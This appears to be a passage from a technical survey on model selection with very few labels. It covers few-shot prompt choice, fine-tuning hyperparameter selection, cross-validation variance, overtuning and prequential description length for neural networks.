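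Perez and colleagues concluded that model selection is "a fundamental roadblock to true few-shot learning". Much of their result follows from the arithmetic of five labels, though. Suppose the prompts' true accuracies are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, and each score adds independent luck with standard deviation $s$. The scores then have standard deviation $\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$, and on average a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of the winner's lead is real. Selection therefore closes a fraction

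$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

of the gap between the average prompt and the best one.

If $\tau=5$ points, the best of twelve prompts is about 8 points above average. If prompts are about 30% or 70% accurate and their errors have a correlation of one half, five labels give $s=14.5$ points. With these values, the formula predicts that selection closes 33% of the gap, which is within the observed 20 to 40%. The match is only rough because the formula describes selection by accuracy, not log loss. Still, ordinary sampling noise seems enough to explain the five-example result.

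The result with forty examples is harder to explain, because luck should shrink to about 5 points and selection should close about 70% of the gap. The prompts may have become more alike, since forty solved examples show the model what the task is, whatever the wording around them. If that cut $\tau$ from 5 points to 2, selection would close only 36% of the gap, but a bad choice would also matter much less. We can't tell from the published curves whether this happened, because they show each gain as a share of the gap.

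Log loss may also be part of the problem. Suppose prompt A gives the correct word a probability of 60% on four examples and 0.001% on the fifth. Its total loss is 13.6, of which 11.5 comes from the single failure. Prompt B gives the correct word 7% every time, for a total of 13.3, so it is selected even though it may have ranked a wrong word first on all five examples. More labels make the estimate of average loss more precise, but the prompt with the lower loss can still be the less accurate one.

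In the formula above, the fraction of the gap closed doesn't depend on the number of candidates. More candidates would still raise the gain in points, because the best of a hundred prompts lies about 2.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.6 for the best of twelve and 0.8 for the best of three.

I therefore read "roadblock" as a claim about using five labels and no other information. Perez and colleagues suggested also using related tasks or unlabelled data, and other researchers have had more success with those.

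### Combining prompts

Schick and Schütze (2021) replied in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* that finding the best prompt may be unnecessary. Their method, PET, turns each input into a sentence with a blank and assigns a word to each class, such as "great" for a positive review. It fine-tunes a separate model for each prompt, adjusting the model's parameters on the labelled examples. Together, these models label a larger set of unlabelled inputs, and a final classifier is trained on those labels.

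They wrote 23 prompts for each of three tasks (sorting news, reviews and questions) and used either 10 or 100 labels. PET consistently beat even the best single prompt. Four prompts did nearly as well as all 23, and performance barely changed when more than half of the prompts were random words. They then ran PET on RAFT, a set of 11 practical tasks with 50 labels each and no validation set. PET scored 69.6 on average, against 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-experts.

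This is good evidence that a few labels can be enough to get good results, but PET avoids the selection problem instead of solving it. It also uses more than the labels. The three-task study had 1,000 unlabelled inputs per task, although text generated by another model worked nearly as well. For RAFT, Schick and Schütze wrote only question-and-answer prompts because that style had done best in the earlier study, so their choice drew on labels from other tasks. This seems sensible in practice, and in Bayesian terms it means they had learned a prior over prompts. But they acknowledged that a user wouldn't know in advance how well PET would work on a new task.

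### Choosing without labels

Unlabelled inputs are often plentiful, and the model's probabilities on them contain some information about a prompt. Sorensen and colleagues chose the prompt with the highest mutual information between inputs and answers. If $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution over answers for input $i$, the estimate from $N$ inputs is

$$H\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\right)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(p_i).$$

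Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even chance between two. The score is high when a prompt leads to confident answers that vary from input to input. Suppose a prompt gives "yes" a probability of 90% on one input and 10% on another. The average probability is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is $1-0.47=0.53$ bits. A prompt that gives "yes" a probability of 90% on both inputs scores zero.

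The experiments used 20 prompts for each of eight datasets. With the largest GPT-3 and 500 unlabelled inputs, choosing by mutual information closed 90% of the gap between the average prompt and the best, and on three datasets it found the best prompt. With very few inputs, even just two, it gave better prompts on average across the eight datasets than choosing by accuracy on the same inputs with labels. As the number of inputs grew, accuracy often became the better guide. The comparison understates the value of labels a little, because accuracy on two examples produces many ties, which log loss would avoid.

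A prompt's mutual information score stays the same if the prompt makes the model swap "yes" and "no" on every input. Five labels would usually expose such a prompt, so they complement the score. Mutual information was also less reliable with smaller models.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, compared label-free methods on 13 datasets with 100 prompts each. No method was best on every dataset. Rewarding balanced predictions worked well when the classes were equally common, and mutual information did best when they weren't. Choosing the prompts with the lowest perplexity, meaning those whose text the model predicts best, did no better than the average prompt. The best existing method reached 88% of the best prompt's F1, a measure of classification accuracy, and a new combination reached 95%. The researchers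 picked that combination as the best of several on the same 13 datasets, so some of the improvement may come from that selection.

One method in this comparison is called "minimum description length" but uses no labels. For each input, it picks the prompt whose predictions have the lowest entropy, which is the expected code length under the model's own predictions. A confidently wrong prompt therefore scores well, even though its code length on the real labels would be very long.

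### The order of the examples

Perez and colleagues averaged over example orders when they compared prompts, but anyone using a prompt has to choose one. Early work on GPT-3 found that reordering the same examples could change accuracy by tens of points. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in newer models, mostly open ones with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across sets. For GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 points against 2.0). Some of this spread is noise, because each accuracy came from 500 questions.

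Li and colleagues could find a good order for the examples in a prompt by testing up to 128 orders on a validation set, but performance levelled off only at about 250 labelled examples, fifty times the number available here. The best order for one set of mathematics problems also did no better than a random order on another. With five labels, it makes more sense to average the model's predictions over several orders than to search for the best one.

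### How much wording matters now

Newer models' accuracy seems to vary less between ordinary rewordings of a prompt, though there are exceptions. Where it varies less, choosing a bad prompt lowers accuracy less, even if prompt selection becomes harder as models grow, as Perez and colleagues expected.

Part of the spread in accuracy between prompts in earlier studies came from how researchers scored the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 differently worded prompts. They scored the answers with conventional rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and also with a language model that judged whether each answer had the right meaning. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard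 deviation was 0.5 points, and for most models on those questions it was about 1 point or less. People who checked a sample of answers across six benchmarks found that 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 prompts.

LAMA also counted only the model's top word, so some of the differences between its prompts may have been of this kind. Such differences still matter to anyone whose software needs an answer in a fixed format.

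Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reworded the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways. The worst rewording lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.4 points and open models' scores by up to 1.2. GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points, but they ran it with minimal reasoning. Typing errors and similar damage to words lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points, and stray characters around the prompt lowered one small Llama model's score by 22. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard errors in the text lowered the score of a more recent model, GPT-5.4 in thinking mode, by an average of 15 points. Such errors are in the inputs, so choosing a better-worded prompt may not prevent these losses.

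Small models remain more sensitive to changes in the prompt. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points when questions were reworded. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's causal reasoning barely changed across eight variations in content and prompting, while the smaller Flash-Lite was clearly affected. Larger systems may now be more sensitive to other choices, and the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points to the output format, the implied grading criteria and the available tools.

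Changing a prompt's wording can change individual answers even when average accuracy is stable. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models and found that 54% of the variability on individual examples, and over 70% on WiC, came from the interaction between the wording and the particular example. A single prompt was rarely the best or worst on every example. Choosing a prompt from five labelled examples can therefore mislead, because the prompt may just happen to suit those five.

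Suppose twelve prompts for a current model average 90% accuracy, with a true standard deviation of 1 point and the same correlation as before. Choosing with five labels would gain about 0.2 points over a random pick, and a perfect choice would gain only 1.6. Five labels are much better at detecting a broken prompt. A prompt with 25% accuracy, as in Gemma's worst case, gets at least four of the five examples right less than 2% of the time, while a prompt with 90% accuracy does so 92% of the time.

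## Choosing fine-tuning settings from a few dozen examples

Fine-tuning adds a second source of luck to selection. If a frozen prompt always gives the same answers, its score can mislead only because of which examples happened to be labelled. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs with the same settings and labels can produce models of different accuracy. A setting can therefore score well because of lucky runs, and that luck does not carry over when someone retrains the model.

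### Sixteen settings and 32 labels

Perez and colleagues tested this kind of selection with ADAPET, then the leading method for learning from a few labelled examples. ADAPET trains a language model to judge whether a label is correct for an input, and to fill in randomly hidden words of the input when given the label. Its developers had chosen its settings using large validation sets.

Perez and colleagues tested sixteen combinations of two settings, the number of training updates (250, 500, 750 or 1,000) and the percentage of words hidden during training (7.5%, 10%, 10.5% or 15%). The tasks came from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks that includes RTE, CB and WiC. Each task had 32 labelled examples, and the researchers repeated the experiment with four different sets of 32.

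Cross-validation used eight folds, each training a model on 28 labels and scoring it on the other four. Description length needed an adjustment because a model can't be fine-tuned on zero labels. The first 16 labels each got a uniform prediction, which adds the same number of bits to every setting's total. Models trained on 16, 18 and so on up to 30 labels then each predicted the next two, so only 16 of the 32 predictions could distinguish between settings.

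| How the setting was chosen | Average SuperGLUE score | Standard deviation across label sets |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of sixteen | 69.4 | 1.5 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 | 2.1 |
| Description length | 73.4 | 2.8 |
| Random setting | 73.9 | 1.2 |
| Best of sixteen | 77.2 | 0.9 |

Both methods did slightly worse than a random choice, but with only four sets of labels, their averages have standard errors of 1 to 1.4 points. The experiment therefore does not show that selection helped or that it did harm. Individual results varied widely. On RTE, the accuracy of the setting chosen by cross-validation had a standard deviation of 7 points across the four sets.

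The ADAPET paper reported an average of 77.3, ahead of PET's 74.1. When Perez and colleagues chose the settings from the 32 labels, ADAPET fell behind PET. They also used a fixed prompt for each task, while the original results used tuned prompts, but this can't explain the drop, because the best of the sixteen settings still reached 77.2 with the fixed prompt.

Like the best prompts' accuracies, that 77.2 is partly due to luck in the test examples, of which CB has fewer than 60. It is also partly due to luck in training. On RTE, the best setting scored 5.9 points above the average one. If all sixteen settings were equally good and training runs varied with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, the gap would be the same, and no selection method could have done better than chance.

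A preliminary analysis with more data suggests that something like this happened. On WiC and MultiRC (a reading-comprehension task), cross-validation needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 examples to choose a better-than-average setting. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a paragraph, it did no better than average even with 9,000. Too few labels can't be the reason, because the sampling error of an accuracy measured on 9,000 examples is only about 0.4 points. Perez and colleagues suspected that retraining with the chosen setting was the cause. The settings may also have differed very little in quality, since hiding 10% of the words, for example, is practically the same as hiding 10.5%.

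### Splitting the labels several times

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *FewNLU*, compared candidates that differed more. They used PET to fine-tune DeBERTa, a stronger model than the one in the ADAPET test, on seven SuperGLUE tasks with 64 labels each. The candidates varied in prompt, learning rate (the size of each training update), number of updates, and how often the model was checked during training, which gave 48 candidates for RTE and 24 for WiC. The prompt mattered most. On RTE, changing only the prompt produced a standard deviation of 10 points in test accuracy, compared with 0.7 for the learning rate and 1.9 for the order of the training examples.

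Their own method, Multi-Splits, works as follows:

1. Divide the 64 labels at random into 32 for training and 32 for validation, and repeat this to get four different splits.
2. For each candidate and each split, train on one half and score the result on the other.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest average score over the four splits.
4. Retrain with the chosen settings on all 64 labels.

Four-fold cross-validation also trains four models per candidate, but each trains on 48 labels, with the other 16 used for validation. Its validation sets never overlap and shrink as the number of folds grows, whereas those in Multi-Splits can overlap and stay the same size regardless of the number of splits. The description-length method kept half the labels for training only and divided the rest into four parts of eight labels each.

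The table gives average test scores and the rank correlation between candidates' validation and test scores, which is 1 if the candidates rank in the same order on both.

| Method | Test score, 64 labels | Correlation, 64 labels | Test score, 32 labels | Correlation, 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | 79.0 | 0.72 | 73.6 | 0.57 |
| Cross-validation | 78.7 | 0.44 | 74.6 | 0.31 |
| Description length | 77.0 | 0.37 | 69.8 | 0.24 |

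Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions also hold with 32 labels. The correlations support this, but cross-validation's test score was a point better than that of Multi-Splits. For these comparisons, they skipped the retraining step and tested the models trained on parts of the data. With 32 labels, cross-validation trained its models on 24 examples, while Multi-Splits used only 16. The test scores therefore reflect the amount of training data as well as the quality of the choice, so the correlations are the better measure of selection.

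### Why the size of each validation part matters

Zheng and colleagues attribute the result to the number of validation examples: 128 for Multi-Splits, 64 for cross-validation and 32 for description length. These are totals over four runs, with 32, 16 and 8 examples per run respectively, which is why the first figure can exceed the 64 labels available. The training totals of 128, 192 and 176 are also correct when counted over four runs.

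However, the 128 validation examples include repeats. Four random halves cover about 60 of the 64 labels, and each label is scored twice on average. Two models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so scoring one label twice gives less information than scoring two labels. If the models made identical mistakes, the 128 results would give only as much information as 51 different labels, fewer than the 64 in cross-validation. The totals do explain why description length did badly, since it scored only half the labels.

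Multi-Splits probably does better than cross-validation because its validation parts are larger. Each part is used both to score a run and to choose which version of the model to keep from 25 or 50 checks during training. Keeping the best of 50 checks on a few labels inflates every candidate's score and hides the differences between candidates. Across different check frequencies on BoolQ, RTE and COPA (a task about causes and effects), the standard deviation was 2.4 to 3.0 points for validation scores but only 0.5 to 1.2 for test scores.

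The problem is worst with leave-one-out. Like four-fold cross-validation, it scores each of the 64 labels once, but its correlations were −0.80 on BoolQ, −0.51 on RTE and 0.20 on WiC. On RTE, the candidate it chose scored 64%, compared with 78% for the one chosen by four-fold cross-validation. Each run has only one validation label and gets a perfect score if the model predicts that label correctly at any check during training, so almost every candidate can look perfect. Fixing the number of updates in advance would remove this flaw and make leave-one-out much more reasonable.

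### How uncertain a cross-validation score is

People often put an error bar on a cross-validation score by dividing the standard deviation of the $n$ individual errors by $\sqrt n$. This treats the errors as independent, but the models that produced them were trained on overlapping data. With 32 labels in eight folds, any two of the models share 24 of their 28 training labels. If those 24 are unrepresentative, both models perform worse.

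*Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) explains that three numbers describe the situation, because all the labels play symmetrical roles. They are the variance $\sigma^2$ of one error, the covariance $\omega$ of two errors in the same fold, and the covariance $\gamma$ of two errors in different folds. With folds of size $m$, each error has $m-1$ partners in its own fold and $n-m$ elsewhere, so the variance of the average is

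$$\frac{\sigma^2+(m-1)\,\omega+(n-m)\,\gamma}{n}.$$

The usual error bar uses only $\sigma^2$ and ignores correlation between errors. For a model with 80% accuracy and 32 labels, it is 7.1 points. If every pair of errors has a correlation of only 0.05, the true standard deviation is 11.3 points, because each error is correlated with 31 others.

Collecting more labels does not necessarily fix this. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) traces the covariance to two effects: models share training labels, and a label that tests one model helps to train another. Both effects shrink in proportion to $1/n$, but the number of other labels each label is paired with grows in proportion to $n$, so the total covariance can stay comparable to $\sigma^2$. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) warns that ignoring the correlations can lead to a strong underestimate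 of the variance.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula can estimate the covariances from the errors themselves without bias for every distribution. Let $\mu$ be the expected error. From one run we can average the squared errors, the products of pairs of errors in the same fold, and the products of pairs across folds. Their expected values are $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, $\omega+\mu^2$ and $\gamma+\mu^2$. Since $\mu^2$ is unknown, the weights on these three averages must sum to zero to cancel it. But the formula above requires weights of $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$, which sum to one.

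*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns a single run of cross-validation, and that independent repetitions of the whole procedure make the variance easy to estimate. But someone with only 32 labels would need 32 new ones for each fully independent repetition. Reshuffling the old labels shows how much the score depends on the split and on randomness in training, but not how much it depends on having drawn those particular labels.

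Selection depends on the difference between two candidates' scores, and error bars on that difference can also be unreliable. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, simulated comparisons in which they knew the true difference and found that the usual standard error was often too small. It was least reliable when data were scarce, when the two models made similar predictions, or when the data contained outliers that neither model could account for.

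In one simulation with 2,000 data sets of 128 observations each, two regression models performed about equally well. The estimated difference in performance had a strong negative correlation with the true difference, so a model tended to look best on the data sets where its real advantage was smallest. The errors were also lopsided, and Sivula and colleagues proved that for one pair of models they stay lopsided however large the data set is. The Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly gives the individual terms random weights, was no better in practice than the normal approximation.

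These were mostly simple statistical models, but neighbouring fine-tuning settings often produce similar models, and 32 labels is a small sample. A lead of one or two standard errors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### Overtuning

The winner's curse can make a long search end with a worse setting than one it had already found. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave a definition of this damage. Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the setting with the best validation score after $t$ trials. The overtuning at that point is

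$$\mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_t)-\min_{s\le t}\,\mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_s),$$

where "test" is the true error on new data. It measures how much better an earlier leader was than the present one. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement that any leader achieved over the first or default setting. Suppose the first setting has an error of 30%, a later leader has 20%, and the final one has 24%. Overtuning is 4 points, and relative overtuning is 0.4. If the final setting had an error of 32%, relative overtuning would be 1.2. Any value above 1 means that the search ended with something worse than its starting point.

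Schneider and colleagues re-analysed seven published collections of tuning runs. About 60% of the runs they analysed had no overtuning, and about 10% ended worse than the first or default setting. These figures exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved the test result by at least 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1 for measures such as accuracy), because dividing by such a small improvement gives meaningless values. The 10% is therefore about 6% of all runs. The share of all runs that ended worse could be well above 6%, because the excluded runs include those in which tuning found nothing better than the first setting, and some of these may have ended worse too.

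The figures also come from larger data sets. The smallest in the collection that Schneider and colleagues examined most closely had 500 examples. More than 15% of the analysed runs in that collection ended worse than they began, and going from 500 examples to 5,000 roughly halved the odds of any overtuning. The trend suggests that overtuning would be more likely with 50 examples, but it can't be extrapolated that far with much confidence.

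Tuning can be worthwhile even when it leads to some overtuning. Someone who tries ten settings and ends with an error of 22%, having passed over one with 20%, has overtuned somewhat but has a much better model than someone who avoids overtuning by trying a single setting and gets 35%.

### Better splits

In the study by Schneider and colleagues, the most dependable remedy for overtuning was to repeat cross-validation with new splits and average the results. Compared with a single validation split, five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation lowered the odds of overtuning by 38% and its relative size, in the runs where it occurred, by 39%. Scoring by log loss instead of accuracy made overtuning slightly more common but less than half as large.

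Another option, which seems to contradict the earlier advice to score all candidates on the same examples, is to draw a new split for every candidate. Overall, this made overtuning slightly more common and slightly larger. But when each candidate had only one validation split and the measure was ROC AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, it lowered the odds of overtuning by 23% and improved the final choice. With a single fixed split, a long search finds settings that happen to suit those examples, and changing the split prevents this. Cross-validation already uses every label for every candidate, so reshuffling helps less there.

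Schneider and colleagues cite a large study in which setting aside a second validation set just for the final choice made the results worse, because it left less data for the search. With a few dozen labels, the harm would be even greater.

### Fixed recipes

One can also skip selection and reuse settings that worked on earlier tasks. Zheng and colleagues tried this on RTE, applying settings that others had published for an older model to DeBERTa. Accuracy averaged 67.4% over five prompts, and settings they found by hand raised it to 70.4%, so settings that suit one model can suit another poorly. Selecting with only a few labels would probably have gained less than those 3 points, because 70.4% is the test accuracy of settings they had specifically searched for. With the published settings, the best and worst prompts differed by 19 points. If labels are scarce, it makes sense to fix the learning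 rate and the number of updates, and to use the labels to choose the prompt.

A recipe counts as fixed only if nobody adjusts it after seeing scores. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, observe that people often try several ways of preparing their data, such as different treatments of missing values, without realising that this is also tuning. The performance they report is then too high because their evaluation doesn't account for this tuning.

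A compromise is to keep the default recipe unless an alternative beats it by a wide margin. Suppose the default and fifteen alternatives are all 80% accurate, their errors have a correlation of one half, and we score them on the same 32 labelled examples. The best-scoring alternative will lead the default by almost 9 points on average, or about three examples, through luck alone. Differences between training runs would increase this lead.

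### Ten validation images

*LAMP* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a default behaves in a current image classifier, which uses CLIP to compare each new image with a few labelled ones. The simple candidate uses only CLIP's final summary of each image. The others mix in predictions based on several layers of the network, with the mixture chosen using labelled validation images.

They tested how many validation images this takes on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in ten classes, with four training images per class. They ran 20 trials, using ten different training sets with each of two versions of CLIP. With one validation image per class, the procedure chose the simple candidate in 19 of the 20 trials. With four per class, the chosen mixtures beat the simple candidate by 3.3 points for one version of CLIP and 4.9 for the other. With all 540 per class, the gains were 5.3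 and 6.7 points.

With ten images, each one counts for 10 points of accuracy, so a true advantage of 5 or 6 points will often not show up. The fallback did no harm, but it lost the whole gain. The 20 trials are also not fully independent, because they all used the same ten validation images, and a different ten might have led to other choices.

Ye and colleagues don't count validation images towards the number of labels, so a "four-shot" result on EuroSAT can depend on 40 training labels and 5,400 validation labels. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning. A rival method, CLIP-LoRA, uses the same hyperparameters for all tasks. Averaged over eleven data sets, its accuracy was 72.5% with one training image per class, against 72.2% for LAMP, and 75.5% with two, against 74.3%. With four or more, it trailed LAMP by 0.3 or 0.4 points. The two methods differ in other ways, so the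 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed settings, but it does show that a method can be competitive without per-task tuning.

The extra labels might also be more useful as training data. In the larger version of the comparison, which covers all eleven data sets, going from four to eight training images per class raised the simple candidate's average accuracy by about 3 points. Choosing a mixture at four images per class raised it by about 1.5 points, even with the full validation sets. The mixture helps far more on EuroSAT than on most of the other data sets, but someone with eight labelled images per class would not know that before trying it.

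## Choosing a neural network by how well it predicts each next label

The prequential code for ten yes/no answers also works for neural networks if each network predicts a label before training on it. Each label tests the network first and is then used for training, so the method needs no separate validation set. The selected network is the one with the lowest total log loss. Because ordinary training is not exact Bayesian updating, this total no longer equals the negative log marginal likelihood.

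### A message that leaves out the weights

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as the length of a message. Alice has a set of inputs and their labels, and Bob has only the inputs. They start with identical copies of a network and agree on every detail of training, including the random seeds and when to stop. Alice encodes the first label with a code matched to the network's prediction, and Bob decodes it with his copy. Both then train their copies on that label, which keeps the copies identical, and Alice moves on to the second label.

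Bob ends up with the trained network although Alice never sent its weights, so the number of parameters doesn't enter the score. Criteria that count parameters fail for neural networks. For example, BIC would give a network with a million parameters a penalty of about 2.8 million bits for fifty yes/no labels, which Alice could send directly in 50 bits. The prequential score puts a large network at a disadvantage only if it predicts worse while labels are few, and often it doesn't. Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) found in *Small Data, Big Decisions* that with about 2.3 training images per class of ImageNet, using sixteen times the standard number of parameters did no harm.

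The starting weights also add nothing to the total, since Alice and Bob both have them. In a pre-trained network, these weights act like a prior. If the pre-training data included the labels, the total will be misleadingly low.

Networks trained on a handful of examples tend to be overconfident, which can ruin their score. A wrong prediction made with 99.9% confidence adds 6.9 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), as much as ten 50/50 guesses. Bornschein and colleagues correct for this with the temperature, a single number that makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme. They usually set it using 10% of the available labels. With twenty labels, that is only two. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, set no labels aside. They adjust the temperature on each new label after scoring the prediction and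 before training on it.

### Rankings from smaller training sets

The 2020 study compared networks on four image collections: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), EMNIST (112,800 handwritten letters and digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs) and ImageNet (1.28 million photographs). The training sets ranged from the full collections down to a few examples per class. If one sufficiently large network beat another at one training size, it also did so at the others, within the uncertainty between training runs. Bornschein and colleagues tried many variations and found no clear exception. They offer this pattern as a hypothesis and know of no theory that would explain it.

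Smaller training sets could even give more reliable rankings. The gap in loss between two networks is widest at an intermediate training-set size, because every network is close to guessing with almost no data and all good networks approach the same lowest possible loss with enough data. Reliable selection depends on this gap divided by its standard deviation, which in many cases was higher with a small or medium training set than with the full one. On ImageNet, 128,000 images gave a strong signal, and training on them took four to seven times fewer steps than training on the full set.

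Although the training sets were small, each network's loss was averaged over 10,000 to 50,000 held-out examples, far more than someone with fifty labels could set aside. The finding still supports moving labels from training to validation. If networks keep their ranking when they train on half of the labels, the other half can make the comparison less noisy. Multi-Splits, the method that did well in the fine-tuning experiments, divides its labels this way.

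The study also estimated description lengths, which correspond to the area under a learning curve. On MNIST, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, shortened the description by 254 nats. As a Bayes factor, that is odds of about $10^{110}$ to 1 in favour of dropout. But the estimate had an uncertainty of 60 nats, which is a factor of $10^{26}$ in the odds, and 254 nats is only 0.004 nats per label over the whole training set. The result is good evidence that dropout helped, but the odds should not be taken literally.

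### Differences that disappear with more data

In the 2022 study, Bornschein and colleagues overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and used the red digit as the label. One network received only the red channel, another received red and green, and a third received all three. After training on 100,000 images, they did about equally well on held-out images, so final performance couldn't distinguish them. However, the red-only network had a description length about 300 nats shorter. Most of this difference came from roughly the first 2,000 images, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant colours. The result held for three architectures.

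A lead of 300 nats over 2,000 labels is 0.15 nats per label. At that rate, fifty labels would give a lead of 7.5 nats. If the difference between two networks' losses on one label has a standard deviation of 1 nat, luck alone would typically produce a difference of about 7 nats over fifty labels. So fifty labels would often be too few to identify the right inputs, even though early predictions contain information about them.

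Each of these networks also used the best of 50 random hyperparameter settings. Alice would have to tell Bob which setting she chose, and naming one of 50 takes 3.9 nats. That hardly matters next to a lead of 300 nats, but it does when sending fifty yes/no labels directly takes only 35. A candidate tuned over 50 settings should therefore have 3.9 nats added to its total when it is compared with one that had a fixed setting.

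In *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks*, Bornschein, Chiappa and colleagues (2021) used early predictions to work out how variables depend on one another. In their simplest example, A influences B and B influences C, and each variable has five possible values. Once B is known, C adds no information about A. A table that predicts A from B has five rows, while one that uses both B and C has 25. With 100 examples, each row of the smaller table has 20 on average and each row of the larger one has four, so the larger table predicts clearly worse. With 1,000 examples, the two predict about equally well, and held-out loss can't reliably distinguish them.

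The informative range for predicting A was roughly 50 to 200 examples, but nobody would know that in advance, and it may differ for B and C. With a running total, there is no need to find the range, because a lead gained there remains in the total. Structures that linked every pair of variables finished more than 50 nats behind the true structure.

A hundred examples might not have been enough to choose the right structure, because the curves for predicting A are averages over 1,000 random orderings of a larger data set. When the researchers used neural networks instead of tables, on more complicated data, the useful differences came from training sets of up to about 20,000 examples.

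### When the first few labels decide the total

Giving so much weight to early predictions is a serious weakness if the aim is to find the network that will eventually predict best. Suppose network A has an average log loss of 0.69 on the first ten labels, no better than guessing, and 0.50 on the next ten. Network B starts out overconfident, with 1.10 on the first ten, but improves to 0.25 on the next ten. The totals are 11.9 for A and 13.5 for B, so A is selected, although B now predicts much better and would have the lower total after seven more labels at the same rates.

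The 2022 study's ImageNet results were similar. DeiT-S, which uses the transformer architecture common in language models, had a higher total loss than a convolutional network called VGG++ (2.73 million nats against 2.55 million) but a lower final error rate on test images (31.7% against 36.8%). If both networks' losses stayed at their final test values, DeiT-S would need about 780,000 more images to overtake VGG++ on total loss.

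Poor early predictions may also have causes other than the architecture. Donoway and colleagues note that a low learning rate can slow early learning and inflate the total, and that the cause can't be identified from the total alone. On CIFAR-10, Bornschein and colleagues reduced VGG++'s description length from 32,400 to 23,300 nats by changing details such as calibration and weight scaling. In their main comparison, VGG++ and a rival architecture differed by only 800 nats. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning each network with similar care, which is difficult with few labels.

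For language models, early losses may mostly reflect an unfamiliar answer format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

### The catch-up phenomenon

A better model can take a very long time to overtake a worse one. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) called this the catch-up phenomenon and illustrated it with the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicted each character from the character before it, and the other from the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The other model predicted better from then on, but its total didn't catch up until about 310,000 characters.

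Bayesian model averaging has the same problem because it weights models by their performance on all the data so far. For about 210,000 characters, it kept following the simpler model while the more complex one was predicting better.

Their remedy is to put a prior on sequences of models instead of on single models. A sequence $s$ might use the simple model for the first 100,000 characters and the complex one afterwards. If $q_s$ is the probability that this sequence gives to the data and $\pi(s)$ is its prior weight, the switch distribution is

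$$p_{\mathrm{sw}}(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_s \pi(s)\,q_s(y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

After each observation, Bayes' rule updates the weights of the sequences. We then select the model with the most weight for the next prediction. In a long text, a switch takes few bits to encode relative to those it saves, since naming one of 310,000 positions takes 18 bits and the switch saves about 40,000.

Suppose the prior gives equal weight to four ways of using networks A and B: A throughout, B throughout, one switch from A to B, and one switch from B to A, with every switch point equally likely. After twenty labels, ordinary Bayesian averaging gives B a weight of 17%, while the switch distribution gives it 78% for the next prediction.

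With so few labels, a prior that makes switching easy can cause a switch because of chance. B leads by 2.5 nats over the last ten labels, but if the difference on each label has a standard deviation of 1 nat, as assumed earlier, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 3.2 nats. Van Erven and colleagues proved that, under broad conditions, their method eventually finds the true model and learns at the best possible rate, but these guarantees are for large samples.

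*Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses the switch distribution to average neural-network classifiers, because ordinary Bayesian weights adjust slowly when the classifiers' relative performance changes. The resulting description length is a score for the whole switching procedure, so it can't be used to score any single network.

### Order and block size

A neural network's total prediction score depends on the order in which it sees the labels, whereas under exact Bayesian updating it would not. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order for every candidate or averaging over several orders.

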